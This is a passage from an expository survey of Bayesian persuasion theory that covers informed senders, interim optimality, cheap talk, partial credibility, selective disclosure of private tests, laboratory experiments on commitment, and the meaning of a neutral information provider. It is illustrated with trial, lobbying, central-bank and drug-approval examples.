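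If the judge treats every unexpected rule as proof of innocence, she assigns guilt a probability of 0 before any result arrives. Bayes' rule keeps it at 0 whatever the evidence, so she ignores even a match from a perfect test. Since no deviation can help the prosecutor, every outcome that some rule could produce with an uninformed prosecutor is also an equilibrium outcome with an informed one, including the one where he orders no test and gets nothing. Koessler and Skreta regard this as unreasonable, because a prosecutor who can prove guilt should not settle for less than the proof would bring him.

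*Interim Bayesian Persuasion* (Perez-Richet 2014), an earlier model of an informed sender, restricts the receiver's beliefs more tightly. The sender is either a high or a low type, and the receiver wants to approve only high types. If a signal could have come only from a high type, she must conclude that the sender is high, whatever she thought when she saw the rule. A high type can therefore guarantee himself approval when a perfect test is available, so he is approved in every equilibrium. In the trial with three verdicts, the same requirement would eliminate the ex ante best rule.

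In Koessler and Skreta's last version of the trial, the judge executes a defendant if she is nearly certain of his guilt, and the prosecutor gets 0 from an execution. A perfect test now gives either type a payoff of 0. The prosecutor would like to leave the judge fairly sure but not certain, but innocent defendants could also have produced any signal that leaves some doubt. A judge who started out assigning probability 0 to guilt can therefore keep ignoring such a signal, and all the outcomes are equilibria again, even under the stricter requirement.

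In other games, perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out the ex ante best rule. Koessler and Skreta give an example with two states and two actions, which can be told as a story about a smuggler. He is on the north road with probability 3/4 and otherwise on the south road, and a patrol must choose one road. The patrol gets 1 for choosing his road. The smuggler gets 3 for getting through in the north, 1 for getting through in the south and 0 if the patrol catches him. He can arrange for the patrol to receive a tip under any rule he chooses.

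If the sender chooses the rule before he knows his route, the best rule is to say "south" always when he is in the south and a third of the time when he is in the north. After a tip of "south", the two roads are equally likely, and the patrol goes south, as he prefers. His average payoff is 1 when he is in the north and 0 in the south.

Now suppose the smuggler already knows his route and switches from the ex ante best rule to giving no tip. The patrol then goes south with some probability β. In the north he gets 3β, which is more than the 1 he gets under the rule if β is above 1/3. In the south he gets 1 − β, which is more than the 0 he gets under the rule if β is below 1. Whatever β is, the smuggler on at least one of the roads gains by switching, so the ex ante best rule cannot be an equilibrium. Full disclosure gives him 0 on both roads and fails for the same reason. In equilibrium he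 gives no tip, the patrol goes north, and he gets 0 in the north and 1 in the south, so an informed sender here discloses less than an uninformed one.

### Interim optimality

Koessler and Skreta's own criterion is *interim optimality*. An outcome is interim optimal if the receivers are willing to play their part in it given the prior, and if no alternative rule has a *credible* belief that upsets it. A belief about which sender types have switched to the alternative is credible if every type it gives positive probability would strictly gain from switching, once the receivers respond to that belief.

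With three verdicts, the guilty type can raise his payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to a perfect test. This gain makes it credible that the guilty type is the one switching, so the ex ante best rule fails. With two verdicts, the guilty type has nothing to gain, so the judge can credibly attribute an unexpected rule only to the innocent type. A judge who does so acquits, which leaves the innocent type with no gain from switching. No credible belief therefore gives either type a reason to abandon the ex ante best rule.

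The criterion lets the sender pick whichever credible belief suits him, which matters in the version with executions. Suppose the judge executes only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9. If she believed, on seeing an unexpected rule, that the defendant was guilty with probability 0.8, she would impose a sentence of three decades, and both types would get 3. Both types gain, so the belief is credible and the ex ante best rule fails here too. The belief is credible even though both types would switch, which might seem to require her to keep the prior of 1/6. Koessler and Skreta justify it by splitting the innocent cases at random, as if each had a numbered ticket. The sender could disclose that a case belongs to a group containing all 100 guilty defendants and only the 25 innocent ones with the lowest tickets. The share of guilty defendants in that group is 0.8, and everyone in it gains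 from the disclosure.

This makes interim optimality a demanding standard, and one might worry that nothing meets it. Koessler and Skreta prove that an interim-optimal outcome exists in every problem with finitely many states, actions and receivers. They do so by showing that the standard admits every "neutral optimum", a solution that Myerson proposed for informed principals in 1983 and proved always to exist. (Myerson's principals do have a stake in the outcome, despite the name.)

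They also prove that every interim-optimal outcome is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. For any rule to which the sender might switch, they construct a game in which an extra player chooses the sender's type to maximize the gain from switching, and the receivers respond as well as they can to his choice. This game is finite, so it has an equilibrium. If some type gained in that equilibrium, the extra player would choose only types that gain, and the receivers' response would rest on a credible belief, which interim optimality rules out. So no type gains, and the equilibrium supplies a belief that deters the switch.

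### When commitment makes no difference

The trial with two verdicts is one case of a general result. If a single receiver has two actions and the sender always prefers the same one, the ex ante best rule is interim optimal. Under that rule, the sender gets his preferred action for certain in every state where the receiver would choose it knowing the state. If he did not, he could change the rule to recommend the action in all those states, and the recommendation would only become more convincing. The only types who could still gain are those in states where the receiver would reject the action if the state were known, and they cannot gain by revealing the state. For problems of this kind, we can therefore assume without loss of generality that the sender commits before learning the state.

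Koessler and Skreta extend the result to many receivers with two actions each, say investing or staying out, when the states fall into two groups. In the first group, the sender's best outcome is that all receivers invest, and each receiver has the strongest incentive to invest when all the others do. In the second group, no receiver wants to invest, whatever the others do, and the sender's worst outcome is that all stay out. They note that many published models of voting and of the adoption of new technology satisfy these conditions.

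The result can fail when the receivers would rather act alone. In Koessler and Skreta's example, two firms each decide whether to invest in a project that is good with probability 0.3. A firm that invests in a good project gets 2 if the other firm also invests and 7 if it doesn't. A firm that stays out of a bad project gets 2 if the other also stays out and 7 if the other invests. The firms' other payoffs are 0. The sender gets 6 if both invest in a bad project, 1 if both invest in a good one, and 0 otherwise. He sends each firm a private recommendation.

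If the sender chooses his rule before he knows the state, the best one gives up any payoff from a good project. When the project is good, he tells one firm, chosen at random, to invest. When it is bad, he tells both to invest with probability 3/14 and otherwise tells neither. A firm told to invest thinks it equally likely that the project is good and it would invest alone, or that the project is bad and the other firm has also been told to invest. It is just willing to follow the recommendation. The sender's expected payoff is 0.9.

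A sender who already knows that the project is good gets nothing from this rule. He could get a payoff of 1 by proving that the project is good, because joint investment would then be an equilibrium. The best interim-optimal rule must therefore give him 1. Under that rule, he can persuade both firms to invest in a bad project only 6 times in 49, and his average payoff falls to about 0.81.

### When a sender would rather prove his case

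With a single receiver, there is often a simpler test for interim optimality. Suppose the sender's payoff depends only on the action, and his value function never rises and then falls as the receiver's belief increases. Koessler and Skreta prove that an outcome is then interim optimal exactly when every type gets at least what he would get by proving the state. Full disclosure always meets this condition, as the work of Grossman and Milgrom suggests, but here other outcomes may meet it too.

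They apply this to a simplified version of Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbyist, who wants the politician to choose the highest of several ranked policies. The politician moves up one policy each time her belief in the good state crosses the next threshold. Suppose there are ten policies, the thresholds are 0.1 apart, each step up is worth less to the lobbyist than the one before, and the prior is 0.45. An uninformed lobbyist chooses posteriors of 0.4 and 0.5, the nearest thresholds on either side of the prior. An informed lobbyist ends up with posteriors of 0 and 0.9, because one who knows the state is good insists on the highest policy. As the number of policies grows, the uninformed lobbyist's disclosure shrinks toward nothing and the informed lobbyist's grows toward full disclosure.

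The sender might even prefer to be unable to prove anything. If he could only make unverifiable claims, the politician would ignore them and act on the prior. Koessler and Skreta show that, with enough rungs, the sender does better on average this way than under any interim-optimal outcome, at almost every prior.

Being able to run tests can also help an informed sender. Koessler and Skreta use an example from Lipnowski and Ravid in which a think tank gets 2 if the government adopts its favourite reform, 1 if it adopts a lesser reform and 0 if it keeps the status quo. The government adopts the favourite when the probability of the good state is at least 2/3, adopts the lesser reform when it is at most 1/3, and keeps the status quo in between. With a prior of one half, the think tank can expect at most 1 from cheap talk. With verifiable tests that produce posteriors of 0 and 2/3, it expects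 1.75, which is the most it could get by committing in advance.

Whether an ex ante best rule is interim optimal also depends on how much the sender knows. Koessler and Skreta return to the trial with three verdicts and give the prosecutor only partial information: he learns either that the defendant is innocent or that the defendant is guilty with some probability t. If t is at most 1/3, one of the ex ante best rules is interim optimal, and if t is higher, none is. At t = 1/3, his private evidence becomes strong enough for a conviction if he shows it to the judge. Above that, he can expect a payoff above 2 by disclosing the evidence and then running further tests, whereas the ex ante best rules never give him more than 2.

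An informed sender can also do as well as an uninformed one when the available tests are limited. Zapechelnyuk proves that if every test leaves some doubt, so that any result could have come from either type, an informed sender with monotone preferences can achieve the same outcomes as an uninformed one, among outcomes that cannot be improved for every type at once. Under this condition, a judge who believes that an unexpected rule came from the innocent type can keep that belief whatever the test result. The equivalence relies on such permissive beliefs, to which Koessler and Skreta object.

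When the available tests are limited, Perez-Richet uses three refinements of equilibrium to narrow down the outcomes. Each depends on which types could plausibly have made an unexpected choice, and all three select the equilibria that the high type likes best. Perez-Richet then considers tests that give a noisy score, where the sender chooses the precision. If the receiver would reject without further evidence, a sender who chose before learning his type would pick an imperfect test, but an informed sender ends up with a perfectly revealing one. If the receiver would approve without further evidence and precision must lie within some range, the high type prefers either the least or the most precise test allowed. A regulator who slightly raised the minimum precision could therefore move every sender from the least precise permitted test to the most precise.

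### Signalling through the choice of test

In both Koessler and Skreta's model and Perez-Richet's, the types never need to choose different rules. Koessler and Skreta's rules can depend on everything the sender knows, so a single rule chosen by every type can reveal whatever the types would have revealed by choosing different rules. Myerson called this the inscrutability principle in his 1983 work on informed principals, and it also applies when an informed party chooses a mediator. In Perez-Richet's model, the low type always wants to copy the high type, even when the available tests are limited.

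When the sender knows something relevant that he cannot prove, his choice of test is informative. A software company may have a good idea of whether customers will like a new program, but a free trial is the only evidence it can offer them. Hedlund (2014), in *Bayesian signaling*, studies a sender whose private information makes him either more or less optimistic about the state. He can run any test of the state, but no test can reveal his private information itself. His payoff rises continuously with the receiver's belief.

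To illustrate the result with the civil case, suppose the plaintiff's private file puts the probability of guilt at either 0.4 or 0.2, with equal probability. His payoff is still the square root of the fine. If the judge knew the file's contents, neither type of plaintiff would order a test, because the payoff is concave. She does not know them, so a plaintiff with a weak file would pretend to have a strong one. To set himself apart, a plaintiff with the strong file must order a test that a plaintiff with the weak file would not want to copy.

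The best such test proves guilt in about 80 percent of guilty cases and never when the defendant is innocent. If it fails to prove guilt, the judge's belief in guilt drops from 0.4 to about 0.12. The plaintiff with the strong file expects a payoff of about 0.55 from the test. With a weak file he would expect only 0.45, because the test would prove guilt half as often, and he gets the same payoff by ordering no test and accepting a fine of 0.2.

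Hedlund proves that this pattern is general. In every equilibrium that satisfies the intuitive criterion, a standard restriction on what receivers may infer from unexpected choices, either the choice of test reveals the sender's type or the test reveals the state. More optimistic senders choose more precise tests because they are more confident of the result. In the example, the optimistic type would get 0.63 if he could open the file, but he gets only 0.55 because he has to convince the judge through his choice of test. The judge is better informed as a result. Hedlund applies this to drug regulation, where a company might be eager to show the regulator its earlier research and the regulator might do better by refusing to look.

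A failed test is also worse news than silence here, whereas in unravelling silence is the worst news. A plaintiff who orders no test reveals that his file is weak but still collects a fine of 0.2, while one whose test fails collects only 0.12. Silence is never the worst news in Hedlund's equilibria, because otherwise the weak type would lose nothing by copying the strong one.

*Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender* (Hedlund, 2017) reaches the same characterisation with a stricter restriction on inferences, the D1 criterion, which attributes a surprising choice to the type who would gain from it under the widest range of responses. *Signaling through Bayesian persuasion* (Hedlund, 2024) finds the conditions for separation with more than two states when full disclosure would lower the sender's expected payoff at every common prior. The result for two states depends on its assumptions.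 Jiang (2024) reports in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* that Kosenko found all types may choose the same test, without fully revealing the state, if the set of tests is limited or the receiver has only a few possible actions.

The strong plaintiff gains from his file and the weak one loses. On average they get about 0.50, while a plaintiff with no file would reveal nothing and get 0.55. When every test is available, a sender cannot gain on average by learning the state first, because an uninformed sender could commit to a rule that produces the same outcomes.

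That reasoning breaks down when only some tests are available. In *On the value of persuasion by experts*, Alonso and Câmara (2018) find the exact condition under which a sender never gains from expertise, which they call sequential redundancy. Roughly, the public tests must be informative enough to stand in for what the expert would know. They also give conditions under which private information strictly helps the sender and others under which it strictly hurts him. For an example of how it can help, suppose the police have a blood sample and a fibre sample, only one of them is intact, and the budget covers one test. A prosecutor who knows which sample is intact, but not whether the defendant is guilty, will always order the right test, while one who does not know will choose the ruined sample half the time, and no test he could order makes up for this.

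### Tests that cost money

In all these models the tests are free. Jiang makes them costly and asks whether better-informed senders still leave the receiver better informed. The sender has a noisy private signal about whether the state is good or bad, and the receiver decides whether to approve. The cost of a test depends on the sender's belief, because that belief determines which results he expects to pay for.

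Jiang derives this cost from a process in which the sender collects evidence piece by piece, and good and bad news may have different prices, C_good and C_bad. For a test that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time in either state, the expected cost to a sender who thinks the state is good with probability p works out at about

1.76 × (p × C_good + (1 − p) × C_bad)

If good news costs 0.05 and bad news costs 0.2, the more optimistic sender, with p = 0.4, expects to pay about 0.25 for this test, while a sender with p = 0.2 expects to pay about 0.30. If the two costs are swapped, the optimistic sender expects to pay about 0.19 and the other about 0.14.

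Either pattern is plausible. A drug company may have to give existing treatments to trial patients who do not recover, which makes bad news more expensive. An entrepreneur may pay engineers a bonus for each prototype feature that works, so good news is more expensive.

When good news is not too expensive relative to bad, Jiang finds that only one equilibrium satisfies the D1 criterion, and in it each type of sender chooses a different test. Every type except the least optimistic runs a more informative test than he would if the receiver knew his type, to keep less optimistic types from copying him. As in Hedlund's model, the receiver learns more because the sender has private information.

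When good news is much more expensive, the most optimistic senders also pay the most for precise tests, and they may no longer be the most willing to run them. Some or all types may then choose the same test, so the choice reveals little or nothing. In some of these equilibria, the test is also less informative than the one an uninformed sender would have run. Jiang offers this as an explanation for why investors often pay for outside experts and technical checks to counter an entrepreneur's private knowledge. They would have no reason to do so if that knowledge always led to better tests.

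## Whether the sender keeps to the announced rule

An outside expert can stop an entrepreneur from choosing a weak test, but a sender can also misreport the result of a good one. Most of the models so far assume that the sender reports truthfully, although Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has an incentive not to. If the judge trusted the announced rule, the prosecutor would gain a conviction by reporting "guilty" for each of the 400 defendants in every 1,000 whose result is "innocent". Every defendant would then be reported "guilty", so a judge who understands this learns nothing from the report and acquits.

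### What cheap talk can still convey

Without commitment, the prosecutor's reports are cheap talk. Whatever the evidence, he would send only the messages with the highest chance of conviction, so all the messages he sends must give him the same payoff. The posteriors after these messages average out to 0.3, so at least one of them is 0.3 or lower, and the judge acquits after that message. She must therefore acquit after every message, though he might still move her belief, for example to 0.2 or 0.4.

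*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) summarises the general result that Lipnowski and Ravid published in 2020 for senders who care only about the receiver's action. A committed sender can join two points on the graph of the value function with any straight line, but a cheap-talk sender can use only a flat one, because with a sloping line he would always send the message at the higher end. The most a cheap-talk sender can get at each prior is given by the *quasiconcavification*, which with two states is the smallest function on or above the value function that never rises after falling. The prosecutor's value function never falls, so the two functions coincide and cheap talk gains him nothing.

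Talk can help when the value function dips in the middle, as it does for Lipnowski and Ravid's think tank, which gets nothing if the government acts on the prior of one half. Suppose the think tank's messages move the government's belief to either 1/3 or 2/3. At 1/3 the government adopts the lesser reform, worth 1 to the think tank. At 2/3 it is indifferent between the think tank's favourite reform, worth 2, and the status quo, worth 0. If it tosses a coin between them, the think tank expects 1 from either message and so has no reason to send the wrong one.

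In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, the standard account of cheap talk, the sender's payoff also depends on the state, and the interests he shares with the receiver can make some messages credible without commitment. Suppose the best policy is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a politician sets policy at her expectation of it. A lobbyist knows the best policy and wants one that is 0.1 higher. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the one they want. He cannot credibly name the exact figure, because if she believed him he would overstate it. He can credibly tell her whether the best policy is above or below 0.3. She then chooses 0.65 if he says above and 0.15 if he says below. If the best policy is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, and on either side of 0.3 he prefers the truthful message.

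If the lobbyist wanted a policy 0.25 higher, there would be no such dividing line and he could tell her nothing useful. Closer preferences therefore allow more communication in this model. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that closer preferences can also reduce communication when the sender can commit to a rule.

### Reports under pressure

Many institutions are only partly independent. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state wants a firm to invest in her country and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. She announces how the bank will produce the report. With some probability, called the bank's credibility, the bank resists her pressure and the firm reads the genuine result. Otherwise, she learns the state of the economy and dictates the message. The firm cannot tell whether she dictated the report.

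The economy is good or bad with equal probability. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, a small investment earns 3/4 or −1/4, and no investment earns 0. The firm therefore makes the large investment if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, the small one if it is at least 1/4 but below 3/4, and none if it is below 1/4. The leader gets 2 from a large investment, 1 from a small one and 0 from none.

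With full credibility, the sender does best by reporting "good" three quarters of the time in a good economy and one quarter of the time in a bad one. The firm believes the economy is good with probability 3/4 after "good" and invests 2, and with probability 1/4 after "bad" and invests 1, for an average of 1.5. Its expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

Suppose credibility falls to 2/3 and she announces the same report. She would dictate "good" whenever she could, so the firm's posterior after "good" would be only 0.625 and it would make the small investment. Her best response is to have the bank reveal the truth. A genuine report is then "good" only in a good economy, while a dictated report is "good" in any economy, so the firm's posterior after "good" is exactly 3/4. The firm makes the large investment after "good" and none after "bad".

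| Bank's credibility | Firm's possible posteriors | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 or more | 1/4 and 3/4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0, 1/4 and 3/4 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 0 and 3/4 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |

A small loss of credibility does not lower the leader's payoff at first, because she can make the official report stricter to offset the dictated ones. At a credibility of 3/4, for example, she announces a report that reads "good" in two thirds of good economies and never in a bad one. Between 3/4 and 2/3 she has to give the firm some definite bad news, so her payoff falls and the firm's rises. Below 2/3, even a perfectly accurate official report cannot raise the firm's belief that the economy is good to 3/4 after "good", and her payoff drops abruptly from 1.33 to 1.

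The prosecutor's payoff also drops suddenly as his credibility falls. If his reports are genuine 80 percent of the time, he can announce a rule that labels only 200 of the 700 innocent defendants "guilty". The genuine reports then mislabel 160 innocent defendants and the dictated ones mislabel 140. The total is 300, as before, so the judge still convicts 600 defendants. Once credibility falls below 4/7, the dictated reports alone mislabel more than 300 innocent defendants, and the judge convicts nobody.

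To find the sender's best payoff in general, Lipnowski and colleagues first consider the messages she dictates. A sender who can dictate always chooses a message with the highest payoff to her, so no genuine message can give her more. They therefore cap the value function at the payoff from a dictated message, then concavify the capped function to find what genuine messages can bring her.

Mistrust can make the receiver better off. Roughly, this requires that a fully credible sender withhold something useful when giving bad news, as the bank does when it leaves the firm's belief at 1/4 instead of revealing a bad economy. The prosecutor withholds nothing when his news is bad, since the judge knows that everyone she acquits is innocent, so she gains nothing when he becomes less credible.

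A slight loss of credibility commonly causes a sudden drop in the sender's payoff. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that if commitment benefits the sender at all, such a drop occurs for some prior and some level of credibility. Drops right next to full credibility are rare, because they occur only when the receiver has to rule out some state before taking the sender's favourite action. If the judge convicted only when she was certain, a committed prosecutor could still convict 30 percent of defendants with a perfect test, but the slightest chance that the prosecutor had dictated the report would leave her in doubt and end all convictions.

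These results assume that the sender cares only about the action. Min lets the sender's payoff depend on the state too and, according to Lipnowski and colleagues, found that a higher probability of commitment never hurts the sender. In the politician and lobbyist's problem, both are strictly better off with some chance of commitment than with none.

### When the receiver can check only the totals

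A university may publish the share of students who received each grade, but outsiders cannot see how it graded any particular student. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study a sender who can break her announced rule in any way that leaves the overall share of each message unchanged. They call a rule credible if no such change would benefit the sender, given how the receiver responds to the messages.

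Their used-car example has the same numbers as the trial. Out of 1,000 cars, 300 are good, and a buyer wants a car only if it is good with probability at least one half. The seller gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. With commitment, she would pass all the good cars and 300 of the bad ones and sell those 600, for a total payoff of 1,200. But if the buyer can check only that 60 percent of cars pass, the seller can fail all 300 good cars and pass 600 bad ones. She still sells 600 cars but also keeps the good ones, which raises her total to 1,500.

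If buyers accept the cars that pass, at least half of those must be good, and some of the cars that fail must be bad. The seller gains by passing some of those bad cars in place of good ones, so she cannot credibly announce any rule that would lead buyers to buy.

Lin and Liu then replace the seller with a school that wants employers to hire its students. The school's payoff is 2 when an employer hires an able student, 1 when an employer hires a weak one and 0 otherwise. The best committed rule is the same as before, but here it is credible. The only change the school could hide would be to pass weak students in place of able ones, and each swap would lower its payoff by 1. The school and the employer both gain most when able students are hired, whereas the car seller most wants to keep the cars that buyers want.

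In general, a rule is credible exactly when the sender cannot raise her total payoff by any chain of exchanges that moves states from one action to another. Lin and Liu apply this to Akerlof's market for lemons, where sellers know more about quality than buyers and some worthwhile trades fail as a result. A seller with commitment would maximize her profit by revealing the quality perfectly. If buyers can see only how often she sends each message, she cannot credibly reveal anything useful.

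The prosecutor gets the same payoff from convicting a guilty defendant as from convicting an innocent one, so swapping them gains him nothing and all his rules are credible. For a sender like this, the commitment assumption requires little more than public totals. But the receiver needs many cases to compare, because a judge who sees one defendant and one report cannot tell whether the prosecutor labels 60 percent of defendants "guilty" or all of them.

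### Tests that the receiver never sees

A sender can report every published result honestly and still depart from the announced rule by running extra tests and hiding the ones that go badly. In a paper that first appeared in November 2025, Arieli and Stewart showed that a sender who tests only in private can often match the payoff he would get if he could commit to a rule, as long as he can always run at least one test.

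Arieli and Stewart also consider a sender who might be unable to run any test. To keep the sender from hiding every bad result, the receiver must respond to silence with the action the sender likes least among those the committed rule produces. A sender with no test has to stay silent, so he gets this action in every state. For a sender who cares only about the action, Arieli and Stewart prove that the committed payoff is still attainable exactly when the chance of having no test is no higher than the lowest probability, in any state, of this worst action under the committed rule. The limit is 1/4 for the central bank. It is zero for the prosecutor, because his best rule never lets a guilty defendant go free, so he cannot reach a conviction rate of 60 percent if there is any chance that he has no test.

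Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, instead assume that the first test is public and any further ones are private. They have drug companies in mind, which must register some trials in advance but can run others after approval and delay or conceal the results. They cite a study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, which found that only about 41 percent of the 4,209 trials that had to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019 did so within the one-year limit.

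A drug approval can illustrate one of their examples. The company gets 0 if the regulator rejects the drug, 2 if she approves it for restricted use and 3 if she approves it fully. For restricted approval, she needs the probability that the drug works to be at least 1/3, and for full approval at least 2/3. If the prior is 0.2, the company's best public trial produces posteriors of 0 and 1/3, and the company gets restricted approval 60 percent of the time.

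At a posterior of 1/3, however, the company would gain from running a perfect trial in private and publishing the result only if the drug works. Suppose the regulator thinks there is an even chance that the company can run such a trial. If the company publishes nothing, her belief that the drug works falls from 1/3 to 0.2 and she rejects it. Dai and colleagues show that in every equilibrium of this example, the company's payoff is lower than its payoff under commitment.

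The damage comes from the regulator's uncertainty about how many trials the company can run. If she knew it could run at most three more, it could run three uninformative ones and publish them all, which would prove it had hidden nothing. Dai and colleagues also show that when she is nearly sure of the number, some equilibrium gives the company almost the payoff it would get under commitment.

When she is less sure, the outcome depends on what Dai and colleagues call credible beliefs. A posterior is credible if the sender could not do better by proving any of the states it leaves possible. The regulator's posterior of 1/3 is not credible, because proof that the drug works would bring full approval. Both of the judge's posteriors under the prosecutor's rule are credible, because at 0.5 she already convicts and at 0 there is no guilt to prove. The prosecutor can therefore still get convictions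 60 percent of the time in some equilibrium, however many private tests she suspects.

The prosecutor and the judge need not play that equilibrium. If there is no limit to the number of tests the prosecutor might be able to run, another equilibrium exists in which the judge treats any remaining doubt as a sign that the prosecutor has hidden proof of innocence. The prosecutor then does best to reveal everything, and his conviction rate is 30 percent.

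Under Arieli and Stewart's main result, the drug company could get its committed payoff, because their definition of equilibrium lets the regulator disbelieve even conclusive proof from a trial she did not expect. If she would disbelieve it, the company has no reason to run such a trial. Koessler and Skreta objected to this kind of belief in the case of the informed prosecutor, and Dai and colleagues rule it out. In the revision of November 2026, Arieli and Stewart also require the receiver to accept proof. The sender can still get the committed payoff if, whatever the evidence has ruled out, the receiver has a response that is no better for the sender than what the committed rule would have given him. This condition holds, for example, when a consumer privately investigates how much he values a product and shows a monopolist only some of the findings.

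### Commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested whether people use commitment as the theory predicts. A discussion paper of the same title (Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, 2019, revised 2021) describes the design. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. The game has the same structure as the trial example, with a prior of 1/3 that the ball is red.

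The sender first announces how often she will send each of three messages, "red", "blue" or a blank, for each colour of ball. She then learns the ball's colour and can secretly change her plan for that colour. The receiver sees the announced plan and one message, which comes from the announced plan with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the treatment, and otherwise from the revised plan. In three of the six treatments the sender can send any message. In the other three she cannot call a blue ball red or a red ball blue, but she can withhold the colour by sending a blank. The 384 participants, all New York University undergraduates, each took part in one treatment and played 25 rounds with changing partners. The analysis covers the last ten rounds.

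Commitment should lead senders to convey more if they can lie and less if they can only withhold information. Without commitment, senders who can lie should convey nothing, while those who can only withhold should reveal everything because of unravelling. With full commitment, senders who can only withhold do best by sending a blank for every red ball and for half the blue ones, which hides the good news. After a blank, red and blue are equally likely, and the receiver guesses red. Senders who can lie get the same outcome by saying "red" in those cases.

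The experimenters measured how much information senders conveyed as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make after seeing the message. This correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal the colour. The table gives the average for each treatment, with the prediction in brackets.

| What the sender may do | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
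|---|---|---|---|
| Send any message | 0.00 (0) | 0.32 (0.50) | 0.34 (0.50) |
| Withhold but not lie | 0.90 (1) | 0.85 (0.57) | 0.77 (0.50) |

Both rows move in the predicted direction. Senders also broke their announced plans much as the theory predicts. In the treatment with 80 percent commitment and no ban on lying, the correlation was 0.43 under the announced plans and 0.02 under the revised ones. Receivers seemed to expect this. Their guesses after "red" depended strongly on the announced plan with full commitment, but hardly at all with 20 percent commitment and no ban on lying.

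The sizes of the effects match the predictions less well. The rise in the top row is 68 percent of the predicted rise, and the fall in the bottom row is only 26 percent of the predicted fall. With full commitment, the two kinds of sender should convey the same amount, but the correlations were 0.34 and 0.77. Lizzeri and colleagues attribute much of this gap to *commitment blindness*, their term for senders choosing their announced plan as if they had no commitment at all. Such a sender always says "red" if she can lie, which conveys nothing, and reveals every red ball if she cannot, which conveys almost everything. With 80 percent commitment, about 30 percent of plays fitted this pattern when lying was possible and 33 percent when it was not.

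Other explanations fit the data less well. An aversion to lying would raise the correlation when senders can lie, but the observed correlation is too low for that. Receivers did make mistakes, but senders who responded optimally to them would have produced correlations of 0.60 and 0.75, so the mistakes account for only about a third of the gap. Lizzeri and colleagues cannot tell why some senders ignore their commitment. These senders may not understand it, may misjudge the receivers, or may find the announced plan harder to work out than the revision.

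The same team ran two more treatments, both with full commitment and no ban on lying. They are not an independent replication, but they address the worry that the game was too complicated. In Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), *Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”*, removing the blank message raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.41, still below 0.50. In the other treatment, receivers earned only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, so they needed a posterior of 3/4 instead of 1/2 to guess it. Senders revealed more, as predicted, but the gap between the average posterior for a red ball and for a blue one rose only from 0.30 to 0.42, while the predicted rise was from 0.25 to 0.63.

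In the treatment without the blank, receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the posterior was above one half and 11 percent of the time when it was below. Almost nine in ten receivers made more than 80 percent of their guesses as if they had a fixed threshold for guessing red. But only a quarter had a threshold within five percentage points of what a perfect Bayesian's choices would have shown, since some demanded too much evidence and others too little. A sender facing such receivers does best to reveal somewhat more than is optimal in theory, because a posterior of exactly one half persuades only some of them.

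Earlier experiments with simpler tasks produced results closer to the theory. Lizzeri and colleagues report that senders' plans were on average close to equilibrium in work by Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov, where part of the equilibrium choice was built into the design. Nguyen let senders pick from a short list of ready-made plans, and a large fraction chose the best one given how receivers behaved.

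### A party with no stake

Every sender in these experiments earned money when the receiver guessed red. By contrast, a laboratory that earns the same fee whatever the verdict gains nothing by misreporting its results. Honest reporting to a judge who believes the reports is therefore an equilibrium, even when the reports are cheap talk. Any rule the laboratory announces is also credible by Lin and Liu's standard.

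The laboratory also loses nothing by misreporting. If the judge ignores its reports, it might as well choose them at random, and random reports that the judge ignores are also an equilibrium. If the test takes an afternoon and nobody can check the result, the laboratory does better to make up an answer than to run the test.

Because the laboratory is indifferent, very small incentives can decide what it does. If it received even a tiny bonus for each conviction, by contract or as a bribe, and nothing else restrained it, it would report a match every time, and the judge would have no more reason to believe it than to believe the prosecutor. In cheap talk, the size of a sender's stake does not matter when he always prefers the same action. A slight dislike of lying, or a small chance that someone will repeat the test, is enough to keep a laboratory with no stake honest. To keep the prosecutor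 honest, a deterrent would have to outweigh the value of a conviction, unless he could hand the reporting to someone bound by a fixed rule.

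## What it means for an information provider to be neutral

A laboratory is neutral in one sense if it has no stake in the verdict. People also call information providers neutral for other reasons, which lead to different disclosure rules.

A thermometer is neutral because it has no aims. It has no preference among disclosure rules, and in Bergemann and Morris's framework it is part of the information structure. A charity that tests kettles aims to leave the public as well informed as possible. A family doctor wants her patients to do well and cares about what they know only because it affects what they do. An inspection firm wants fees and, once paid, does not care what anyone does with its findings.

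### One laboratory, three possible aims

If the laboratory in the trial example earns a fixed fee for each case, its payoff is the same whatever the judge believes. Its value function is therefore flat and equals its own concavification. Every rule is optimal for the laboratory, including no test, a perfect test and the prosecutor's rule, so the persuasion model does not predict which one it will use. The customer may then choose the rule. If the customer is the prosecutor's office, the laboratory can use the prosecutor's rule, report every result honestly and be indifferent to the verdict, and the judge will still convict 60 percent of defendants.

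Suppose the laboratory wants the judge to reach the right verdict, so that its payoff is the same as hers. Let μ be the probability she assigns to the defendant's guilt. With the payoffs that Kamenica and Gentzkow give her, the laboratory's value function is max(μ, 1 − μ), the larger of her expected payoffs from convicting and acquitting. Its graph is a V, with height 1 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle. Because the function is convex, full disclosure is best. At the prior of 0.3, full disclosure raises the expected payoff from 0.7 to 1.

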